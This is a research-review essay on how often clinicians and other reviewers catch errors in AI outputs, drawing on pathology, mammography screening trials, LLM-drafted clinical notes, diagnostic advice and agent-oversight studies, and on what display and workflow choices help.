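Pathologists, who diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue, also check AI output. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists classify 115 slides of throat tissue as normal, mildly precancerous, severely precancerous or invasive cancer. Each pathologist read the slides both with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The researchers randomised which came first, which avoids the mammography experiment's order problem.

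Thirty-nine slides showed invasive cancer, and the AI's published sensitivity implies that it missed six of them. The eight pathologists therefore had 48 chances in total to catch a missed cancer. They failed to diagnose the cancer 19 times, so they were right about 60% of the time. They noticed an error slightly more often than they corrected it. One specialist, for example, rejected the AI's verdict of "mildly precancerous" but chose "severely precancerous" instead of cancer.

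The AI probably did not cause most of the 19 shared misses. The pathologist had recognised the cancer when reading without AI in about five, but had apparently missed it both with and without AI in the rest. The six slides were difficult, with damaged tissue, awkward cuts or a cancer growing beneath a normal surface.

The pathologists did better on false findings. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the AI mistook severe precancer for cancer on only three slides, and that the pathologists corrected all three, including two that the AI had labelled with high confidence. But the accuracy figures in the same paper imply that the AI wrongly labelled six slides as cancer, so the three reported errors may not be all of them.

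The AI missed six cancers, and each time the screen showed that its confidence was low. Less experienced pathologists still tended to accept its verdict, sometimes calling an invasive cancer normal or only mildly precancerous. Specialists who got these slides wrong tended to make less serious mistakes.

The AI still improved the pathologists' work overall. They identified 82.7% of cancers without it and 88.8% with it, because it helped them catch more cancers than it led them to miss. When the AI had correctly identified cancer, they wrongly overruled it about 6% of the time.

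### Checking text written by language models

A language model's draft can be wrong in many more ways than a verdict on a slide, and often nobody knows how many errors it contains. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians checked 100 AI-drafted messages to patients for errors and flagged 57 of them, while two automated checkers flagged 43 and 36. The physicians may have caught more of the real errors or had a lower threshold for objecting. They flagged faults in clinical reasoning more often than the software did, and poor communication less often.

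Studies of AI-drafted messages in everyday use have a similar limitation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians almost always edited the drafts before sending them, and that researchers commonly measured how much they changed. But the amount of editing doesn't show whether clinicians caught the errors, since a doctor can rewrite the greeting and overlook a wrong dose. When Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts, physicians missed most of them.

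*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 notes that a model drafted for patients leaving an emergency department, and found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. The error is realistic because the model made it itself, but with only six chances to catch it, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

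The same researchers found six drafts that had left something out. These were less clearly errors, because when the physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time. Counting every omission as an error would have given the physicians a low catch rate for failing to add details they didn't consider worth including.

People seem to be much better at catching mistakes that show up in the text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left/right confusions in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. Many of these mistakes can be found with a limited check, so the high catch rates are weak evidence of how well the same radiologists would notice a fluent, consistent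 report of the wrong diagnosis.

*For the record* reports that human review also reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But software that mishears a word may produce a sentence that makes no sense, which is easier to notice than a plausible falsehood.

### Wrong diagnostic advice

Checking diagnostic advice is harder than proofreading because the doctor has to decide whether the reasoning is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. All the physicians had completed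 a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

The physicians with the original recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations had been altered to be wrong in three of the six cases. The second figure includes the unaltered cases, so it isn't a catch rate. If the second group was also right in 90.5% of its unaltered cases, it was right in roughly 62% of the altered ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Using the trial's adjusted difference between the groups, 18.3 percentage points, the estimate is about 54%.

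Even this doesn't quite measure how often the physicians caught an error, because some of them may never have seen it. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The catch rate among those who read the wrong advice could be lower than these estimates suggest, because a physician could have made the right diagnosis without consulting ChatGPT. It could also be higher, because a physician might have noticed that the advice was wrong without finding the right diagnosis.

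The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with wrong advice than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison, and incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy below the unaided level. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since all the physicians had taken it. A follow-up with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time to test warnings.

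### How comparable are the catch rates?

The table below puts the main results together. Where researchers counted only correct final answers, the true catch rate may be higher.

| What people checked | Kind of error | How often it was wrong | Who checked | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | Missed and false findings | Always, in the last block | Students and doctors | 58% |
| Mammogram categories | Wrong category | 12 of 40 | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% (correct answers) |
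| | | | Moderately experienced | 25% (correct answers) |
| | | | Very experienced | 46% (correct answers) |
| Marks on mammograms, by AI | Missed cancer | 14 of 60 | Experienced screening readers | 39% |
| | False finding | 14 of 60 | Same readers | 39% |
| Marks on mammograms, by AI or a radiologist | Missed cancer | 52 of 1,760 | Radiologists with 3 to 18 years' experience | 38% |
| | False finding | 394 of 1,760 | Same radiologists | 49% |
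| Throat tissue slides | Missed cancer | 6 of 115 | Pathologists, mixed experience | 60% (correct answers) |
| | False cancer | 3 of 115 reported | Same pathologists | 100% |
| Diagnostic advice | Wrong diagnosis | 3 of 6 | Physicians trained in AI | Roughly 54–62% (correct answers) |
| Discharge notes | Invented treatment | 1 of 50 | Six physicians | 83% |
| Radiology reports | Planted slips | Planted in a set of 200 | Senior radiologists | 89% |
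| | | | Less senior radiologists | 80% |

Some of the gap between the 58% for heart sounds and the 20% for mammograms in the last column comes from the number of possible answers. Heart sounds have only two, so guessing would catch half of the errors, while someone guessing among several BI-RADS categories would usually be wrong. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that doctors are better at checking heart sounds than mammograms.

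Catch rates also depend on which errors a study uses. Taib and colleagues used a real tool's mistakes, and most readers without AI also misjudged the normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked. Researchers who plant errors can make them as easy or as hard to catch as they like. Comparing the catch rate with readers' unaided performance on the same cases helps correct for this. A catch rate of 39% is a large drop when readers found 71% of the same cancers on their own, but an improvement when they had cleared only 21% of the same normal mammograms.

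Clinicians would probably catch a smaller share of errors in normal use, because the AI in most of these experiments was wrong far more often than hospitals would tolerate. The pathologists' 60% catch rate comes from an experiment with a more realistic rate of missed cancers, 6 slides in 115, but they knew they were in an experiment, and the AI made many other, less serious errors on the same slides.

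Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies, because the readers or the cases are the same. Very experienced radiologists were less likely to accept a wrong mammogram category than inexperienced ones who saw the same set, and second readers rejected marks on large calcium deposits three times as often as marks on benign masses. The evidence is less consistent on whether readers catch false findings more often than missed disease. They did in two of the three studies that compared the two, and caught both equally often in the third. A missed cancer usually has worse consequences for the patient than a false finding.

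## What helps reviewers notice errors?

Gaube and colleagues set out three preconditions for monitoring an AI: information that could reveal the error has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To catch a bleed that the software missed, for example, a radiologist needs to have the scan on screen, see the bright spot and recognise it as blood. Improving one precondition does little good if another fails, so highlighting the spot won't help a radiologist who mistakes it for calcium.

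Reviewers can also notice errors using information from outside the scan. Gaube and colleagues mention reliable estimates of the AI's confidence, outputs that break a known rule, and signs that a case differs from the AI's training data. Reviewers need this information early enough to act on it, and hospitals can make it hard to use by spreading it across several computer systems.

### Where do checks fail?

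*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a programming experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, shows how often checks fail at each point. Thirty-six people each completed six short tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Two of each person's tasks contained a "silent defect", an error that passed the automatic checks. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not have revealed the error, but trying a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

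Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they produced no evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five, they produced the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in the other four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory automatic check, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work.

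Most of these failures therefore came from missing information. The share would probably be lower in radiology. A programmer has to think of a test that would expose the error, but a radiologist usually already has the image and is more likely to overlook something in it.

Programming skill seemed to help people check the agent's work. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

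### Does judging first help?

A reviewer who records an answer to a yes-or-no question before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and if they differ, one must be wrong. Judging first also makes the reviewer look at the case before knowing what the software found. This helps because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving their own answers, which they could then change. The researchers treated the majority view of at least ten other radiologists as the right answer. The table covers the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the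 majority view is most trustworthy there.

| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologists right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who judged first did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. If every answer that differs from the AI's counts as an objection, *d′* is about 2.1 for the group that saw the AI's output from the start and 2.0 for the group that judged first. Judging first seems to have made radiologists more willing to disagree with the AI without making them better at telling when it was wrong. But the groups were small, and a difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

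The AI's influence also depended on how urgent the finding was. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment before seeing it. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings.

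Judging first didn't take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual radiologists varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Reviewers who answer independently can see when they disagree with the AI, but not who is wrong. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept their own view in about 95% of disagreements. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They probably should have reconsidered more often, because the AI was right about 94% of all findings and they were right about 90%.

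In the heart-sound experiment, people who judged first seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Reviewers who form an independent answer won't override the AI if they give up that answer as soon as the AI disagrees. An independent answer also can't help when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, because their answers match.

Earlier experiments with non-experts, which Fogliato and colleagues summarise, also had mixed results. Judging first made people less likely to accept wrong advice in one experiment but had no detectable effect in another. Judging first may be worth the modest extra effort, but a hospital also needs a good way to settle the disagreements it reveals.

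### Can a better display make errors easier to notice?

In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Braun, Greve and colleagues asked 187 people, mostly students, to compare five CVs with the details that an AI had extracted from them (*Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, 2022). For about half the participants, the display coloured the source of each detail in the CV, drew a line from it to the extracted version, and showed how certain the AI was. These participants caught 93% of the errors, compared with 88% for the others.

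Showing the details in small batches made no clear difference overall, but it seemed to help when errors were rare. When the AI made only 5 errors instead of 20, participants caught 91% of them with batches and 84% without. This is encouraging for diagnostic software, whose errors are also rare.

However, checking was unusually easy because participants only had to compare two pieces of text. The AI's certainty scores were low only for details it had got wrong, so participants could have found the errors from the scores alone, whereas real software can give wrong details high scores. The researchers counted only caught errors, so they would not have noticed if the better display also led to more false objections.

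The result was less favourable for a more difficult task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested displays for an AI agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The agent normally provides a long record of its steps, with screenshots. The new display added a list of requirements for a correct answer, marked to show whether the agent had met each one, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item showed the relevant part of the record.

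Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when participants spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

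The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false objections, since participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The green ticks beside requirements may have contributed, because the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't.

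The study had only twelve participants, so even the time saving is uncertain. Many of them also did the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Still, the result is a reason to test a new display by counting the errors users catch and the false objections they raise, instead of asking them whether it helps.

Confidence was just as uninformative in the programming experiment. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

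People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative, but only relative to their own usual rating. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. A reviewer's report of checking a case less carefully than usual might therefore be more useful to a hospital than a report of being confident.

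### How much weight should the AI's answer get?

A reviewer who has noticed a disagreement still has to decide what it means. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how 227 radiologists combined an AI's estimates with their own when reading chest X-rays. The AI gave the probability that a patient had each of several conditions. Measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

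When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own estimates closer to the AI's but didn't become more accurate on average. Seeing the estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. It reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist would have been confident without AI that the condition was absent. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, slightly improved their accuracy.

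Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. If radiologists give their own information its proper weight, which they roughly did, the model simplifies to

new odds = own odds × *L*^*b*.

Here *L* is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the condition is present than when it is absent, and *b* is the weight the radiologist gives to the AI. A weight of 1 is correct as long as *L* measures only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists mistakenly used a weight below 1 and mistakenly treated the AI's output as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

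Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 0.25). The AI then gives an output that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. If this were entirely new information, the odds should rise to 1, or a 50% chance. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5) only doubles the odds and arrives at a 33% chance, which is too low.

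But suppose the AI based its output mostly on the same shadow. Among X-rays that look like this one to the radiologist, that output might be only 1.5 times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent. The odds should then rise to 0.375, or a 27% chance. The radiologist's estimate is still 33%, so it has moved too far towards the AI's even though the radiologist gave the AI only half weight.

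### Can radiologists trust AI both too little and too much?

This double counting is one reason reviewers can underweight an AI on average even though other studies find overreliance. Another is that those findings, such as the ones from the mammogram experiment, come from cases where the AI is wrong. Even a reviewer who gave an accurate AI exactly the right weight would repeat some of its errors. Reviewers can therefore rely too much on an AI's wrong outputs while relying too little on its outputs overall, most of which are right.

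How much weight reviewers give an AI's answer is also separate from how much effort they put in themselves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked non-experts to judge whether statements were true or false, with help from an AI. Participants gave the AI's estimates too little weight, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A radiologist could search a scan less carefully because the software cleared it, then trust their own impression from that quick search too much. Skipping part of the search is automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's sense, even if the radiologist has a low opinion of the software.

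The fact-checkers mainly overestimated the reliability of their own information, whereas the model of the radiologists describes them as giving the AI too little weight. Telling people to trust the AI more might therefore not fix the problem. It could even make matters worse for radiologists who already count the same shadow twice, once when they see it themselves and once when the AI flags it. Knowing whether the AI had picked up something they hadn't seen might help them more.

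### Do confidence scores help?

In principle, a reviewer can use a score to decide how much weight to give an output and which outputs to check most carefully. But the chest X-ray experiment shows that doctors can become less accurate when they see uncertain predictions. A radiologist who is rightly confident that a lung is clear may become less sure after seeing the AI put the chance of disease at 50%.

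A flag can also influence reviewers more than the score next to it. The veterinary software displayed a red triangle beside findings that it scored at 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw its output from the start reported 20% of the findings scored from 55% to 59%, but 48% of those scored from 60% to 65%. Some increase is reasonable, since findings with higher scores are more likely to be real. But the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who made their own judgments before seeing the output and rarely changed them afterward. The triangle therefore seems to have led radiologists to give too much weight to a small difference in score.

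A low score may also fail to make people careful, as it did with the less experienced pathologists in the throat-tissue study.

Scores were more helpful to the non-experts checking facts. When people made all the decisions, those who saw the AI's estimates were more accurate than those who got no help. They did about as well when the AI gave only three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true". But when the AI was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its answer.

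These results don't show that confidence scores help non-experts more than clinicians in general. The tasks and AIs were different, and a score's usefulness depends on its accuracy. If software assigns high confidence to its worst errors, sending reviewers to the low-confidence cases will direct them away from those errors.

### When do explanations help?

Plausibly, an explanation helps reviewers notice errors only when it lets them check the answer. If the software marks the spot that led it to report a bleed, the reviewer can examine that spot. A general description of how the software analyses scans doesn't help, because it would be the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

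Some of the evidence supports this rule. Before the final test of their display, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of the web agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can carry out a reasonable plan incorrectly. The comparison is weak evidence because each summary came with different questions, which may have differed in difficulty.

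The type of error also seems to affect whether clinicians notice it. In the double-reading study, radiologists rejected false marks on large calcium deposits far more often than those on benign masses, so showing them where to look was not always enough for them to recognize an error.

Reviewers can still miss errors when they're able to check an answer, though. The final display linked each requirement directly to the evidence for it, yet participants caught no more errors than before. They often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. An explanation can make this worse by drawing attention to what the AI did and away from what it left out. Several participants wanted to see which sources the agent hadn't consulted, and one said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

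A radiologist would have the same problem with a scan that the software had cleared. A list of the regions the software couldn't analyse well might help, because it would give the radiologist somewhere to start looking. Without a list like this, explanations are likely to help more with false findings than with missed ones.

Confidence scores can be useful without explaining an answer. Seeing probabilities alone made the fact-checkers more accurate. The rule that an explanation is of little use if the reviewer can't check anything with it may be right, but it doesn't apply to these scores.

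### Does it matter whether people think an AI gave the answer?

Reviewers may interpret the same error differently depending on who they think made it. To test this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's work that already had a score of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an algorithm had. The score was always wrong, as some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2.

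Every teacher also saw a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, so they could work out the fair score without grading the answers themselves. The researchers measured the gap between the fair score and the one the teacher gave.

When the score was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points if the score was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labeled as an algorithm's. In a regression analysis, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

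Even the larger estimate is modest, since a teacher who left the harsh score unchanged would have had a gap of 3 points. Teachers corrected a good part of the error under either label, but they didn't remove all of it, even though they had a list of the right and wrong answers in front of them. This is further evidence that people don't always correct errors they are able to check.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers left more of the harsh score in place because they saw the algorithm as capable and responsible. But the teachers rated the algorithm lower on average than a colleague, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The label may have influenced them in some other way.

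The result also may not apply to medicine. In the experiment with physicians described earlier, wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. Hiding that an output came from an AI would also deprive reviewers of useful information, since software and doctors make different kinds of mistakes. A hospital would probably gain more by telling reviewers which mistakes to expect.

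### Do warnings and feedback help?

A general warning that the AI makes mistakes may make people more suspicious. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of the people who received information about AI errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who didn't. These figures are based on what people reported and don't measure how many of the errors they caught. Someone who knows that there were errors may be more inclined to remember noticing one. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong, 24% and 21%, didn't differ significantly.

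Reviewers can learn more about what to look for from feedback on actual results. Halfway through the programming experiment, participants found out how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often produced evidence that could expose the defect. When they had such evidence, they recognised the defect in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15.

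Because everyone received the feedback, some of the improvement could have come from practice. Participants' confidence stayed about as high as before, so they seem to have improved at checking but not at judging how well they had checked.

An obvious failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In some tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks and participants saw a message explaining the problem. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the 11 cases came from only six people. If the same happens in hospitals, a radiologist who catches an obvious mistake in the morning will be little more likely to notice a subtle one in the afternoon.

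## Which clinical workflows ask only for checking, and how have they done?

In almost every clinical workflow that uses diagnostic software, clinicians still do some or all of the reading. Trials usually compare patients' results with and without the software, so they measure what clinicians and software achieve together. That matters most to patients, but to measure what the checking contributes, you also need to know how the software would have done alone, or which of its outputs the clinicians overrode and whether they were right to.

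Breast screening has the most evidence. In programmes where two radiologists read every mammogram, the suspicious ones usually go to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Some programmes have added software to this process, and others have used it to replace one or both radiologists for some women.

### AI as an extra reader

Adding software as a third reader leaves both radiologists' work unchanged. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists read without seeing the software's result, and the consensus meeting then discussed every case that a radiologist or the software had flagged. The two radiologists together flagged 105 cancers. The software flagged 102, including 10 that neither radiologist had flagged, which raised detection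 by 9.5% to 115. It also added 861 cases to the meetings and led to 149 more recalls.

The software missed 13 of the cancers, including four that were triple-negative, a type that tends to be aggressive. At least one radiologist had flagged each of the 13, but the radiologists were reading independently, not checking the software's output for errors.

The consensus meeting did check the software's output. It recalled 149 of the 861 women whom only the software had flagged, and ten of those recalled had cancer. If none of the women it dismissed had cancer, it rejected 712 of 851 false flags, a catch rate of 84%. Radiologists in the laboratory studies caught far fewer false findings, but this meeting had the advantage that two of its three members had already read the mammogram and seen nothing suspicious. These figures don't show how many cancers the meeting dismissed, because the study counted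 a cancer only if the meeting had recalled the woman.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, also used software as a third reader. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports how each kind of flag was handled at the meeting.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
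| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

Radiologists at the meeting were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the software, although the software's flags led to twice as many cancers being found. They were also more likely to recall a woman flagged by two radiologists than a woman flagged by one radiologist and the software, although 9 cancers were found in the first group and 61 in the second. The radiologists seem to have held the software to a stricter standard than they held each other.

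The panel probably should have recalled more of the women the software flagged, but the table doesn't prove it. A panel that recalls only the most alarming cases will find cancer in a large share of them, so almost all of the 1,800 software flags this panel dismissed could still have been false. Only following up the women whose flags it dismissed would show how many of them had cancer.

One of 14 British sites that tried another such system had a much worse experience, according to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*. Among nearly 10,000 mammograms, the software flagged 1,135 that radiologists did not. The site recalled only one of the women flagged this way, and she didn't have cancer. Radiologists also flagged eight cancers that the software missed. The site's experts concluded that the software wasn't accurate enough, and they may well be right. But the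 checkers could have rejected 1,134 of the 1,135 flags either because they checked carefully and the flags were wrong, or because they had stopped taking the flags seriously.

Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that departments should track how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If someone accepts 99% of the results from a tool that is 95% accurate, she says, "we go talk to that rad". This would identify radiologists who almost never object, but not those who object at the right rate but to the wrong outputs.

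### Reading everything, sorted by AI

Software can also sort the cases before anyone reads them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but the software labelled 57% of the mammograms "normal" in the reading list, and a radiologist could go through those one after another. The software also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. Radiologists judged these before seeing any alert. If a radiologist cleared one, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change their mind or reject the alert.

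When at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, sometimes after seeing whether it had labelled the case normal, so the two groups of women differed from the start. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results with several methods.

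Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. Consensus meetings then recalled 541 of the women whose alerts were accepted, and 204 of those recalled had cancer. If the rejected alerts were all false, individual radiologists dismissed 57% of the false alerts, the meetings dismissed most of the rest, and 17% led to an unnecessary recall. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to see whether any of the rejected alerts had correctly flagged cancer.

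The "normal" labels provide rare evidence of how well people catch cancers the software misses in everyday work. The software also rated the mammograms in the comparison group, though neither radiologist used it to read them.

| Mammograms the software called normal | At least one radiologist used the software | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
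| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,745) | 25 (1 in 4,287) |

Radiologists using the software questioned mammograms it labeled "normal" about as often as those reading without it, but they found cancer in them only about half as often. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. This is what you would expect if the label led them to search less carefully.

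The evidence is weak, though. With so few cancers, chance could just about explain the difference. Some radiologists in the comparison group had probably seen the label in the case list before switching to their usual viewer. They may also have switched because a mammogram looked odd, since the usual viewers had better tools for examining suspicious cases. That would have moved cancers into the comparison group.

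Looking for the software's misses took a lot of work. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal, compared with 67 seconds on the others. If both readers took 39 seconds, they spent about 3,400 hours on the 154,891 "normal" mammograms, or roughly 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers. They also recalled about 95 women for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these mammograms, detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

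### One reader instead of two

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the strongest trial of AI in screening because it randomly assigned women to groups and then followed them to find the cancers that screening had missed. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 Swedish women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading.

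The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Conti, Capetti and colleagues report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that the radiologists first read each mammogram without the software's marks, then looked again with any marks showing. The number of readings fell by 44%, which implies that about 12% of the mammograms had two readers.

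*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. A higher detection rate could simply mean finding more harmless cancers, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

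| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which goes a little further than the evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the drop from 93 to 82 could be chance. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not much worse, because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval stays below that limit. This is still an impressive result for a workflow that removes almost half of the reading.

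The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening anyway, and others might never have caused harm. In an earlier analysis of part of the trial, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ (they had not spread into the surrounding tissue). *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

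MASAI provides little evidence about error detection. A radiologist read every mammogram, so nobody only checked the software's output, and the trial had no group in which the software worked alone. The 82 interval cancers are the ones that the software and radiologists together did not detect. A low number could mean that single readers often found cancers in mammograms with low scores, or that those mammograms contained few cancers. Comparing the cancers found at each score with the interval cancers at the same score would help distinguish these explanations.

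### No reader for the cases AI calls normal

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and let the software clear some mammograms by itself. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that 31,301 women each had their images assessed in two ways. In one, two radiologists read everything without AI. In the other, software cleared the low-risk cases, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy cut readings by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also raised recalls by 15%, too much to meet the trial's standard.

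Radiologists read every case in the standard strategy, so the trial shows what human readers would have found among the cases the software cleared. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports 11 cancers in those 19,917 cases, and finding each one took about 3,600 readings.

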